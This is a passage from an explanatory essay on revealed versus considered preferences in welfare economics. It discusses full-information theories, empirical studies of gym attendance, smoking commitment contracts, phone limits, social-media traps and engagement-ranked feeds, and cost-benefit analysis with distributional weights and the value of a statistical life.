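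This verdict depends on his having acted on Sunday. If he had only made a promise to himself, he would not have made a choice to stop. Bernheim and Rangel would let an economist use his own account as evidence that he had misunderstood something on Wednesday, but not in place of a choice. If he also orders cartons online on quiet mornings, his remaining choices conflict again, even if he sincerely says that he wants to quit. Their caution protects people from officials who claim to know what they want, but it can also overlook the considered preferences of people who never act on them.

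Whether the smoker's choice is a mistake also depends on how cues affect the brain. If the shop window leads him to expect more pleasure than he will get, he has misjudged an option. If the window only makes him want the cigarette more, and he still correctly predicts its taste and effects, it is harder to say what he has misjudged.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

Railton's approach is appealing partly because the person's own motives still determine what is good for her. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that this holds however unlikely the circumstances in which she would have those motives. Other philosophers have asked whether the fully informed person would still be enough like her for the motives to count as hers.

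Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives fully, an adviser would have to know what it is like to live each of them, but some lives can only be experienced by someone who doesn't know the others. For someone who has known only life in an Amish community, the experience depends partly on not knowing the alternatives, so an adviser who remembers city life can't share it. He might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but he would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and nobody knows how a mind would react to that.

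Sobel thinks that the limits Railton removes help shape how people come to value things at all. Murphy (1999) compares this point to a complaint about Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be. Critics objected that people so detached from their own lives would have no basis for choosing.

Rosati (1995) asks whether people can evaluate a possible life except from within the outlook that life would give them. Murphy also reports her doubt that an ideal self's desires would have any authority over the actual person. The smoker might reasonably ask why he should listen to an ideal adviser who has lived many lives and never lacked willpower. Railton can answer that the adviser wants what is best for the smoker as he is. But if their values have diverged, the smoker may no longer be able to recognise the adviser's idea of what is best.

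In some cases more information wouldn't help, because the choice changes what the person wants. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt high standards for marriage, find that her own falls short of them and wish she were single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she were married. She could know all this in advance and still not know which preference to follow.

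Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds another difficulty in Railton's formula. A person's fully informed self can't reasonably want him to have a desire that would be irrational for him to have. Suppose the smoker has a rare gene that protects him completely from the effects of tobacco, but no test for it exists. His informed self knows smoking won't harm him, but on the smoker's own evidence, it would be reckless to stop worrying. His informed self therefore can't reasonably want him to want cigarettes, even if smoking would be good for him.

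These objections are strongest when a person is choosing between whole ways of life. An ordinary smoker deciding whether to quit has a narrower question. He needs to know only roughly what the habit will do to his lungs, how bad the first few weeks without it will be, and how much former smokers miss it a year later. An adviser who knew these things would still be recognisably the same man. A little of Sobel's problem still remains, because the day after he stops he can hardly think of anything but cigarettes, and a year later he may no longer remember how good one could be.

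### The rational agent inside

Many economists hope that an observer could remove a person's errors and find a definite preference underneath. Thoma (2020) notes that measuring welfare by people's preferences is attractive partly because it lets economists stay humble about what is good for others. Evidence that choices vary with irrelevant details threatens this humility, because economists can no longer simply follow people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein responded by judging welfare by what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

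Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use the shell's psychology to explain mistakes, but they don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whatever is at the front, as he feels inclined to do, without error. He could instead adopt a fixed rule to be consistent, but that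 rule would be arbitrary, and an economist would have no reason to attribute it to Joe.

Their argument also fits a famous case in which the statistician Leonard Savage corrected his own preferences after considering two choices that the economist Maurice Allais had devised.

| | Option | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
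| | Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice | Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| | Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. This pattern contradicts expected utility theory, which he had defended as a standard of rational choice. He then imagined each gamble as a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so both choices depend only on whether he would rather the other 11 gave him $500,000 for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said that he had corrected an error.

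Savage did reflect, and he was satisfied with the result. But Infante and colleagues point out that he reached it by giving priority to a third question that he felt more confident about. Someone who started from a different question might have revised the other preference and been just as satisfied. Savage's reflection may have created his considered preference instead of uncovering one he already had.

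*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification needs no hidden agent if economists treat rationality as structural, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together, and not as a way of reasoning. An economist can then ask what Joe's preferences would be if they were coherent without supposing that some part of him has already worked this out. This answers the complaint about psychology, but there is usually more than one way to make conflicting preferences coherent. Joe's preferences would be as coherent if he always took the fruit as if he always took the cake.

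Infante and colleagues criticised Hausman, among others, for recommending purifying preferences to measure welfare. In a later reply, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. He had also said that sound reasoning need not produce a complete ranking, which leaves room for cases like Joe's.

The smoker has told his wife what he wants and has already acted on it once, so an observer can see that Wednesday's purchase goes against his own aims without imagining a rational agent inside him. Joe's choice of cake goes against no such aim, because he has never resolved to eat fruit. Infante and colleagues grant that it may be reasonable to describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as torn between a deliberate system and an automatic one.

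Sugden would prefer economists to stop looking for people's true preferences and instead give people more opportunities to do whatever they turn out to want. He thinks citizens who know their choices vary with context might still want public officials to respect those choices. This approach suits Joe well, but it suits the smoker less well if he wants the shop to refuse to serve him.

### Two senses of "preference"

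Some of the disagreement may come from the word "prefer". In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo starts from an example of Hausman's. Jill has promised her husband that she will stay sober, so she drinks water with dinner. One could say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that she preferred water because of her promise. Both descriptions are natural, and Fanciullo argues that they use "prefer" in different senses.

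A behavioural preference reflects everything that moves a person to act, including duty, while a genuine preference reflects only what attracts or repels them. In one of Fanciullo's examples, Jill has a behavioural preference for water but a genuine preference for wine. His other example is someone who goes to the dentist while hating the thought of it.

By definition, people always choose what they most prefer in the behavioural sense, but satisfying such a preference may do them no good. Someone who chooses ten minutes of torture over twenty gets what he prefers but is hardly better off. By contrast, Fanciullo holds that a person is at least somewhat better off whenever a genuine preference seems to her to be satisfied. In his view, economists who infer welfare from choices go wrong by using "preference" in the behavioural sense when they talk about choice and in the genuine sense when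 they talk about welfare.

Neither sense is the same as considered preference, as the smoker's case helps to show.

| Person | Chooses | Feels attracted to | Endorses on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | Water | Wine | Water |
| The dentist's patient | Going | Staying at home | Going |
| The smoker | The cigarettes | The cigarettes | Going without |

Jill and the patient resist what attracts them, and their choices match what they endorse. The smoker gives in, so his choice matches his genuine preference instead. Fanciullo accepts that if someone genuinely prefers addictive drugs to sobriety, the drugs plausibly make that person better off at the time, considered in isolation. The smoker's cigarette may likewise do him some good on Wednesday evening, even if he would be better off over his whole life without it.

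The close link between choice and behavioural preference is also less informative than it looks, because Fanciullo defines one in terms of the other. Suppose a man drinks petrol from a bottle he believes contains gin. As Hausman would point out, his choice of bottle shows only what he preferred given that belief. Allan Gibbard, in a summary in Fehige and Wessels's collection, doubts that preference, understood as a disposition to choose, would do much to explain behaviour in a scientific psychology.

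Genuine preferences are hard to measure. People are often wrong about their own feelings, so asking them isn't enough, and their choices are an even worse guide. Fanciullo tentatively suggests that economists could look instead at people's opportunities to satisfy their genuine preferences, through health, work, hobbies and friends, for example. A free clinic to help the smoker stop would be such an opportunity, but so would a cheaper pack of cigarettes. Anyone deciding which to offer him would have to know more than what attracts him at a particular moment.

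## How often do purchases and clicks depart from what people say they want?

Researchers can't observe what a smoker would want if fully informed, but they can compare what people do with what they predicted they would do, what they paid to stop themselves doing, or what they said they wanted to see. The gap is much larger for some products than for others, and not all of it comes from weak willpower.

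### Gym members who stayed at home

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001, using records of the contract each member chose and every visit they made. At two of the clubs, a member without an employer discount could pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

Gym members who paid more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average. Each visit cost them over $17, when a pass would have cost $10 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit, and on average they lost about $600 over their membership.

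Gym users predicted 9.50 visits a month but averaged 4.17. At the average monthly fee of about $79, 9.50 visits would have cost a little over $8 each, so the monthly contract would have made sense if people had gone as often as they expected. Buying it was consistent with their plan, and they departed from that plan each day they chose to stay home. Someone who saw only the contracts would think members exercised about twice a week, and wouldn't learn from the visits alone that they had meant to go more often.

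Some members may dislike paying for each visit. Others may choose a flat fee deliberately, so that the price of a visit is never an excuse to skip one. Neither motive explains why the predictions were so inaccurate. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence explains most of what they found, but they allow that people may overestimate either their self-control or how efficiently they can fit exercise into their lives. For example, a woman who thought the trip to the gym took ten minutes may not wish she went more often once she learns that it takes forty.

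Memberships also lasted an average of 2.31 full months after the member's last visit. Monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, even though they paid extra to be able to cancel at any time. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, while annual ones ended unless the member signed up again. Automatic renewal is poor evidence that a member still wants to belong.

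### Paying to lose a choice

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered randomly chosen smokers in the Philippines a savings account that let them put money behind their wish to stop. Smokers deposited money for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Innovations for Poverty Action explains in its summary of the trial that the rural poor in developing countries often lack access to nicotine substitutes and counselling.

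Eleven percent of the smokers accepted the offer. Smokers who were offered the deposit, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. If the offer had no effect on people who refused it, the difference among those who accepted was about 27 points. The overall effect was still present in surprise tests at 12 months, when the deposit was no longer at stake.

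A man who signs such a contract risks losing money that any other savings account would pay back whether he smoked or not. If he expected to want the same thing for all six months, he would have no reason to accept the penalty. Signing shows that he wants to stop, expects to be tempted, and wants giving in to cost him money. Because this is an actual choice, made in advance, even Bernheim and Rangel could count it, though it shows only what he wanted on the day he signed.

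People may also sign because they misunderstand the terms or want to please the person offering the contract. Researchers can check for this by offering the same people one contract that rewards doing more of something and another that rewards doing less of it. Anyone who accepts both probably isn't expressing a considered wish. In the smoking trial, the urine tests provide some protection against this problem, since wanting to please someone wouldn't by itself change the result. The tests also matter because, as Giné and colleagues disclose, Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

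The 89 percent who refused the contract may have wanted to quit just as much as those who signed. Suppose a smoker would give $60 to be free of cigarettes in six months. He thinks he has a 10 percent chance of quitting alone and a 30 percent chance with $20 at stake. The contract raises his chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth $12 to him. But he also has a 70 percent chance of losing the $20, which costs him $14 on average. He sensibly refuses because he knows how strong his craving is.

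A smoker who feels certain that he can stop unaided will refuse too, because he sees no need for the contract. If he is like the gym users, he is wrong. Others may refuse because they might need their savings for an emergency before the six months are up. People sign only if they want to change, foresee the temptation, believe the contract will work and can afford it, so low demand is a poor measure of how many people have a considered preference for stopping.

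### Limits on a phone

Many more people restrict their own future choices when it is easy to do so. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits for other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases participants who reached a limit couldn't override it immediately.

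In one experiment, participants could set limits on their own screen time. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78 percent set limits tight enough to bind and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the option to set limits cut the time people spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. By this measure, they were content to leave most of their screen time unchanged.

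The figure may understate the problem because use is habit-forming. In the same experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped they still spent 19 minutes a day less than the others. If scrolling today makes people want more tomorrow, each lapse also adds to later use. Using a model that includes this effect, Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would eventually spend 48 minutes a day less on these apps, a fall of 31 percent. The Hamilton Project (2026) puts the share at about one-third, but that figure comes from the same 2020 experiment.

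The 31 percent estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, and the volunteers weren't typical of American adults. Allcott and colleagues also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and they expect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance.

People predicted their phone use more accurately than gym members predicted their visits. Those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. Most of them could roughly predict their use, which may help explain why so many more people accepted phone limits than smoking contracts. Another possible reason is that phone limits, unlike the smoking contracts, put no savings at risk.

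### When it is worse to leave alone

Someone who limits her screen time while her friends stay on an app may spend the evening wondering what they are saying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to separate the value of using an app from the harm of being left out of it.

Researchers asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. As with the water filters in Ghana, a random draw set the offer, so students had no reason to misstate their price. The researchers then described a larger study that would go ahead if they could recruit more than two-thirds of the students at a university. In one version, they would ask every participating student to deactivate in return for payment. In another, one student would choose whether all the participants, including that student,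 deactivated together.

| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| This student, after researchers have asked the others to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual way to value a product is to ask how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that method, TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. But she would also pay $24 for a campus without TikTok. If we set the value of that campus at zero, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 to her. Leaving alone would make her $55 worse off, at −$79, so she keeps using it. The $55 is the difference between two outcomes that are both worse for her than a campus without TikTok.

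She could have all the facts, think about the decision for a week and still be right to keep her account, so none of this requires a lapse of self-control. A limit on her own phone would not help, because it would push her towards −$79. She would still prefer a campus without TikTok, and that preference is just as considered. The two preferences are consistent because they compare different alternatives, but her willingness to pay reveals only the one she can act on alone. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap.

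About 60 percent of TikTok users but only 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone leave, and the average amount for Instagram was close to zero. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same experiment, adds that 83 percent of students who didn't use TikTok would also have paid for others to leave it. Users who wished the platforms didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Some mentioned addiction, so a student can stay on a platform because others do and also scroll for longer than she means to.

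Students who agreed to take part may have been unusually tired of social media. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who started the survey were willing to join a deactivation study. But 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. Students also thought the large Instagram study had only about a 45 percent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

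A student might pay some or all of the $24 to stop other people from using TikTok because she disapproves of it, much as Sen and Williams's Mr A wanted above all for someone else not to read a book. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps and found that users put a large positive value on the apps' existence, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies is unlikely to explain the $24. Disapproval of social media in particular could still explain some of it, and a government deciding whether to act on the figure would need to know how much.

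### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Many social media companies choose what to show people by predicting what they will click on, reply to or linger over. In effect, they treat each of these actions as a revealed preference. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets this method chose for them.

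In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. They showed the person both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

Users rated the tweets the algorithm selected slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary). But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the tweets it selected overall were more hostile towards the other political side.

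Twitter's own randomised experiments found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues conclude that this feed served people's revealed preferences better than their stated ones, especially on politics. The differences in ratings are small, though, and for tweets as a whole they favour the algorithm. A chronological feed doesn't record considered preference either, since people follow accounts for many reasons and may have found some of them through the algorithm.

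The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. The fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed.

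That could be what these users want on reflection, or just a quick reaction recorded in a survey. Answering a question about a tweet takes only a little more thought than lingering over it. The pool of tweets was also small, and about half of it had already been selected based on engagement, so users who might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents had few to choose from. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered a single moment in each person's feed.

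### Two selves and one screen

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a company could serve people badly even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at one item after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

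- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants to be there.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

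A visit has two parts. While the reflective self still wants more, she gains v̄ − W from each item, and this part lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough and gets nothing further from the content. She can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self, so she sees another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the two parts together gives

average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

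average value of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, and she stays away if a visit would have negative value. The company sees how many items she looks at but not what they are worth to her.

A higher p raises the number of items and lowers the value. For example, if v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.75, she wants four items on average and gains 2 from each.

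| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Average items seen | Average value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4/5 | 8 | 4 |
| 8/9 | 12 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the company makes its content more moreish, its records show her visits getting longer until she suddenly quits. Her longest visits come just before that point, when they are worth nothing to her. But visits can also get longer because the content is better. If p is 0 and better content raises q to 0.875, she again sees eight items on average, but the visit is now worth 16 instead of 4. The company can't tell from the number of items alone which of these has happened.

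Moreishness isn't always bad, because the qualities that keep people consuming on impulse may also be ones they value on reflection. Suppose v̄ rises with p, from 3 when p is 0 towards 4 as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0 to 1/2 then increases the value of a visit from 8 to 9. Raising p further to 4/5 reduces the value to 7.2 even though the number of items rises from 5 to 8, so higher engagement no longer indicates higher value.

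Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, there are only two possible reasons. Either it tempts the user's impulsive self more strongly to keep going, or it holds her reflective self's interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen even if she has no impulsive self. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap may watch eight short videos that are worth 0.5 each to her, when four better ones would have been worth 2 each. She gains 4 in total instead of 8, despite watching twice as many videos.

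Maximising engagement does nearly as well as maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A company could check whether this is true of its content by asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed. In the example with p at 4/5, people wanted to see four items and saw eight. Zero regretted time would be a poor target, however, because people who never open the app also have none.

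The person in the model also has more foresight than many people do. She judges the average value of a visit correctly, so she never keeps returning to an app that harms her. If p is really 9/10 but she thinks it is 4/5, she expects to gain 4 from a visit but loses 1 on average. She might then keep visiting indefinitely, much as gym members kept paying.

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but this choice doesn't follow from the mathematics. Anyone who thinks the impulsive self's enjoyment also matters would add it to the value of a visit, which would make the most engaging content look less harmful.

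### Wishes that people don't act on

What people say they want can be as misleading as what they do. It is pleasant and takes no effort for people to say they will go to the gym nine times next month, so some of the gap between planned and actual visits may reflect how they like to think of themselves. A company that gave everyone what they claimed to want might fill their feeds with documentaries they wouldn't finish.

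Asking people to pay for what they say they want is one way to test how much they want it, and some of these wishes look modest. Participants in the phone experiment would give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' use of the limits. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, so that is about 55 cents for each hour avoided. The price may understate how much they cared, because phones already come with free limits, although these are easier to override. Still, it suggests that many people regard their extra scrolling as a nuisance rather than a disaster.

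People probably also gave some answers to please the researcher. This is less likely to explain why people kept their limits for weeks, when they could have relaxed them for the following day at any time. Allcott and colleagues also found that people who wanted the limits tended to score higher on separate measures of addiction. On Twitter, users trying to look fair-minded would have rejected attacks on the other side, but on the whole users did not.

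Some apparent lapses are changes of mind. But most people in the phone experiment kept their limits, and they would probably have dropped them if they had decided that they liked scrolling after all. Allcott and colleagues also report that participants with limits said their screen time was closer to their ideal. Among the smokers, the effect on quitting outlasted the penalty by six months. This is consistent with a sincere wish to stop, although cravings may also fade once people have gone without cigarettes for a while.

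The gym records are harder to interpret because people with different preferences can leave the same record. Suppose two women stop going in March but don't cancel until May. One found that she hates treadmills and took up walking instead, so her absence reflects what she likes. The other still means to go every week but doesn't. A researcher could ask each of them whether she wishes she went more often, but the first might also say yes because people are supposed to say that about the gym.

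## Should public decisions rest on willingness to pay?

Governments also treat purchases and survey answers as evidence of what people want, and use them to judge public projects, usually through cost-benefit analysis. When a project would help some people and hurt others, an analyst adds up the most the gainers would pay for it (their willingness to pay) and, separately, the least the losers would accept as compensation (their willingness to accept). The project passes if the first total is larger.

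Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks set out the reasoning behind this test in 1939. Robbins's attack on comparing people's satisfaction had seemed to leave economists unable to judge any policy that hurt somebody. Kaldor replied with the example of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain, whose abolition made bread cheaper but landlords poorer. He argued that an economist could still recommend abolition if the gainers could fully compensate the landlords and remain better off. He considered whether they should actually compensate them a political question.

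There is little to object to in a decision if the people who gain from it compensate those who lose, because then nobody ends up worse off. But the losers don't benefit from compensation that could have been paid and wasn't.

### Early flights over a poor neighbourhood

Suppose an airport wants to allow flights before six in the morning. Ten thousand passengers, each with an income of £70,000, would pay £100 a year for the earlier flights. Ten thousand people with incomes of £17,500 live under the flight path, and each would need £60 a year to put up with the noise. The passengers gain £1 million a year and the residents, who receive no compensation, lose £600,000, so the project passes a cost-benefit test by £400,000 a year.

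The residents would settle for £60 partly because they are poor. Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which count a pound for more when it goes to, or comes from, a poorer person. The British government's guide to judging public spending, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, has this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households. They then use the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as a person gets richer. With an elasticity of 1, a pound is worth twice as much to someone on half the income. With an elasticity of 1.3, it is worth about 2.46 times as much (2 to the power of 1.3).

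If the national median is £35,000, each pound the residents lose counts as £2.46, and each pound the passengers gain counts as about 41p.

| Elasticity | Passengers' gain | Residents' loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | £1,000,000 | £600,000 | +£0.40 million |
| 1.0 | £500,000 | £1,200,000 | −£0.70 million |
| 1.3 | £406,000 | £1,477,000 | −£1.07 million |
| 1.5 | £354,000 | £1,697,000 | −£1.34 million |

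HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible estimates of the elasticity. The flights fail at any value above about 0.37, so they fail at all three. But if each resident needed only £20, the flights would pass at 1.0 and fail at 1.3. The British government uses both values, 1.0 when it discounts future benefits and 1.3 when it weights incomes.

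If each passenger paid a resident £80, everyone would be £20 better off and the flights would pass the cost-benefit test with or without weights. A poor weighted result can therefore be a reason to require compensation rather than ban the flights. But compensation is difficult because somebody has to identify the people affected, and those people have a reason to exaggerate how much the noise bothers them.

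Some economists defend the unweighted test by saying that people who lose from one project will gain from another. That might be true if losses fell at random. But noise reduces an unweighted total least when it falls on people who would accept little money to put up with it, so the same neighbourhoods could keep losing.

A better argument against weights is that they can justify very wasteful projects. At an elasticity of 1.3, a pound for a resident counts about six times as much as a pound for a passenger, so a project could pass even if it cost passengers £6 for every £1 that reached residents. A cash transfer would probably waste far less. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, a critique of American weights introduced in 2023, warns of substantial inefficiencies if officials apply them to property losses. It also objects that the weights assume everyone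 gets the same satisfaction from the same income.

Cash is a good answer if the residents will receive it. Otherwise they may lose sleep for years without compensation, even if economists recommend that someone pay it.

### The value of a statistical life

Many public projects reduce the risk of death, and analysts need a way to compare this benefit with the cost. *Your Money or Your Life*, in The New Republic, starts from the finding that American workers who face an extra risk of death of 1 in 100,000 each year earn about $61 more on average. Together, 100,000 such workers would earn an extra $6.1 million, and the added risk would kill one of them on average. That $6.1 million is the value of a statistical life. The EPA once used this figure, and Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that it came mostly from studies of risks in workplaces and consumer products.

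The $6.1 million figure is the total of what many workers accept for small risks of death. None of them agreed to die for that amount, and a worker who takes $61 for one of those risks might refuse any sum for certain death.

The formula from the pharmacy example shows why the value rises with income. Suppose survival is worth V units of well-being to a person, a dollar is worth λ units, and a safety measure cuts her risk of death by a small amount r. She gains rV units, so she would pay about rV/λ dollars. Dividing by r gives

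value of a statistical life ≈ V / λ

A rich woman is willing to pay more than a poor one even if V is the same for both, because λ is smaller for the rich woman. The poor woman's lower figure therefore doesn't mean she has less to live for.

A 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used such differences between countries. According to *Taking All Men Are Created Equal Seriously*, it valued an expected death at $1.5 million in wealthy countries, $300,000 in middle-income ones and $100,000 in poor ones. Critics called this fundamentally unfair.

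Government agencies usually apply one average figure to everyone in the country. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) reports that supporters think this respects people's equality and takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich. The Center for Progressive Reform, a campaign group, argues in *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that if the figure varied with income, a rule on toxins in caviar would be stricter than a rule on toxins in food that poor people eat.

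Using an average figure for everyone also makes some of the adjustment for income that distributional weights are meant to make. If an analyst instead started with each person's own figure, V/λ, and multiplied it by a weight proportional to λ, the income difference would cancel and leave V. In practice it may not cancel exactly. Suppose the figure is $20 million for someone on twice the median income and $5 million for someone on half of it. If the weights use an elasticity of 1.3, the weighted figures are about $8.1 million and $12.3 million, so the poorer person's safety counts for about 1.5 times as much as the richer person's. The critique of the American weights warns of this kind of unequal protection.

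### Who pays for the protection?

Sunstein had earlier argued for letting the value of a statistical life vary between people. In the 2023 article, he argues that whether a uniform value helps the poor depends on who pays for the protection. In his main example, the value of a statistical life is $1 million for poor people and $20 million for wealthy people, but the government uses an average of $10 million for everyone. A poor person would pay $10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but the government acts as if she would pay $100.

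Suppose a device that removes this risk from a car costs $60. It is worth $100 by the average figure, so the government requires it in every car, and buyers pay for it. A poor buyer spends $60 on something worth $10 to her, and is $50 worse off by her own judgment. If the government had used her own figure, it wouldn't have made her buy the device.

The result reverses if the government gives the device away. She then gets something worth $10 to her for nothing, whereas a government using her own figure would not have spent $60 on it. She might prefer the $60 in cash, but the uniform figure still benefits her unless the money came from a programme that helped her more.

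Construction workers are in a similar position if their employers' wealthy customers pay for a new safety rule. In Sunstein's example, the workers' own figure is $2 million, so each would pay $20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk. They get the protection free, as long as employers don't recover the cost by cutting wages or jobs.

Rich and poor people usually share both the costs and the benefits of reducing air pollution, so an analyst has to estimate each group's shares. If poor people pay 49% of an $800 million cost and receive 2% of a $1 billion benefit, they pay $392 million for $20 million worth of protection. If they pay 51% of a $100 million cost and receive 98% of a $2 billion benefit, they pay $51 million for $1.96 billion worth. Poor people would value these benefits at less than the official figures. If they valued them at only a tenth of those figures, they would lose in the first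 case but still gain in the second.

Sunstein warns that adding distributional weights to the benefits can hurt poor people further. If the government doubled the $100 benefit of the car device because the buyer is poor, it could require her to buy one costing $190. This happens only if the analyst weights her benefits and not her costs. The uniform figure already multiplies the $10 she is willing to pay by ten. If the analyst also multiplied her $60 cost by ten, the weighted cost would be $600, against a benefit of $100, and the analyst would reject the device.

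The $10 she would pay may be a poor measure of what she would gain from the device. Sunstein makes an exception for people who lack information or have a bias such as limited attention, and the Kenyan bed-net trial suggests that people can also bid low because they are short of cash. But making her pay $60 would leave her with even less cash. Someone who thinks she needs the device, regardless of what she would pay, therefore has a much stronger reason to give it to her than to make her buy it.

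Property raises the same problem. Sunstein imagines a rich community where the average home is worth $3 million and a poor one where it is worth $200,000. If a flood-protection fund counted only the dollar value of the damage, it would save one expensive home before fourteen cheap ones. Yet a family in the poor community that loses its only home may be harmed at least as badly as a family in the rich one. Sunstein therefore thinks weights would help the poor here, because the government is paying for the protection.

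### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks willingness to pay is the wrong kind of evidence for many public decisions, even if everyone has the same income. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney had planned a ski resort. Few of them wanted to hike there, and many said they would visit the resort, but almost all of them said Disney should not build it.

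Sagoff explains this by separating what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. A student who would enjoy skiing at Mineral King can think, without contradicting herself, that the country should leave the valley undeveloped. An analyst who looked only at what she would spend on ski passes would count her as a supporter of the resort.

The analyst could also ask what she would pay to protect the valley, and count that sum against the resort. Sagoff thinks this treats a judgment as if it were a desire. If she says that building the resort would be wrong, she is making a claim that other people can dispute with reasons, and the amount she would pay has no bearing on whether she is right. A judge doesn't decide a case by asking which side would pay more to win. Some people refuse to name a sum in such surveys, perhaps because they see the question the same way.

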